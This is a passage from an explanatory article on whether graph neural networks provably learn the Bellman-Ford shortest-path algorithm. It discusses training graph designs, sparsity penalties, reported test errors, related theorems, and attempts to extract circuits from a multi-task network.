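The other is a ladder-like graph with two rows of nodes. Edges within a row have weight 0, and diagonal edges between the rows have weight 1. The source is at the start of one row, so the far end of that row has distance 0 and the far end of the other row has distance 1. The two far ends have the same kinds of edges around them, so the network has to carry information along the rows to tell them apart. Each step requires a layer that uses both the neighbour's estimate and the edge weight, and the ladder is long enough to require $K$ such layers.

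The remaining graphs are short paths. Most have a first edge with a weight from 0 to $2K$ and a later edge with a weight of 0 or $2K + 1$. The first edge needs this many weights because the minimum might sometimes select a value that didn't come along the path. Nerem and colleagues show that this can produce at most $K$ different answers, which leaves enough ordinary cases to determine the factors.

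In the 2026 conference version, Nerem and colleagues describe the approximate result as a statement about distances, not as a claim that the network implements Bellman-Ford with a small error. But the third step of the proof applies to any network that meets the conditions, so such a network relaxes edges in rounds, with slightly wrong factors.

### How the design and the penalty narrow the candidates

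The training answers alone would not identify Bellman-Ford, because Dijkstra would also get every required one right. All the required training graphs except the ladder are paths, on which the two algorithms have the same estimates after every step. On the ladder, $K$ steps of Dijkstra also give every node the same estimate as $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford, because Dijkstra moves along the source's row.

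The network's design rules out algorithms that need information from distant nodes, because that information takes too many rounds to arrive. The penalty then rules out computations that the design allows but that need more weights, such as a rule that fits short paths and fails on larger graphs. The theorem covers every possible setting of the network's weights, so it can't miss a candidate algorithm, as a test that compares a few named algorithms can.

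Experiments by Nerem and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty matters in practice. They trained one-layer networks on one round of Bellman-Ford, with and without the penalty. The training error was 0.002 in both cases, but the test error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it. For two-layer networks that learned two rounds, the test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

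They also ran two-layer networks three times in a row, for six rounds. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, the error rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0041 for the network trained with the penalty, but from 0.0183 to 0.0951 for the other network. This is good evidence that the first network learned an update rule, because the rule kept working on estimates it had produced.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach a low enough loss, as Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues point out. Its penalty is the number of non-zero parameters, which gradient descent can't minimise directly, so the experiments use the L1 penalty instead. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues avoid the problem by training small networks on an algorithm's individual instructions and then using them at every node of a graph. They prove that this can execute Bellman-Ford exactly with high probability, although the proof assumes infinitely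 wide networks and limits the number of neighbours per node. Because they put the algorithm into the training data, there is little left to identify.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem with a weighted L1 penalty, which gradient descent can minimise. This version needs only $K + 1$ training paths. But the network must have exactly $K$ layers and may pass only one number through each minimum, and the penalty and the training edge weights grow exponentially with $K$. The paper doesn't prove that gradient descent succeeds either, but in its experiments the test error did not increase from graphs with 64 nodes to graphs with 1,024.

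They also prove a more general result for many other algorithms, including the one Google originally used to rank web pages. If the training examples cover the possible inputs closely enough, and a penalty limits how sharply the network's output can change between them, then a low loss guarantees nearly correct answers on all inputs. This identifies only the function the network computes, not the algorithm, because the proof doesn't use the values between input and answer.

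No comparable theorem covers the seven-task network. It has to perform several tasks with one set of weights, it was far from perfect on most of them, and training left it much less sparse than the shortest-path network. He and colleagues could find the right circuit in the shortest-path network just by picking the largest weights. Here, that method did worse than the others on most tasks, and it can't separate the tasks because it gives the same circuit for each. The better methods found circuits that reproduced much of the network's behaviour, but these had hundreds or thousands of connections, and He and colleagues did not reduce any of them to a formula.
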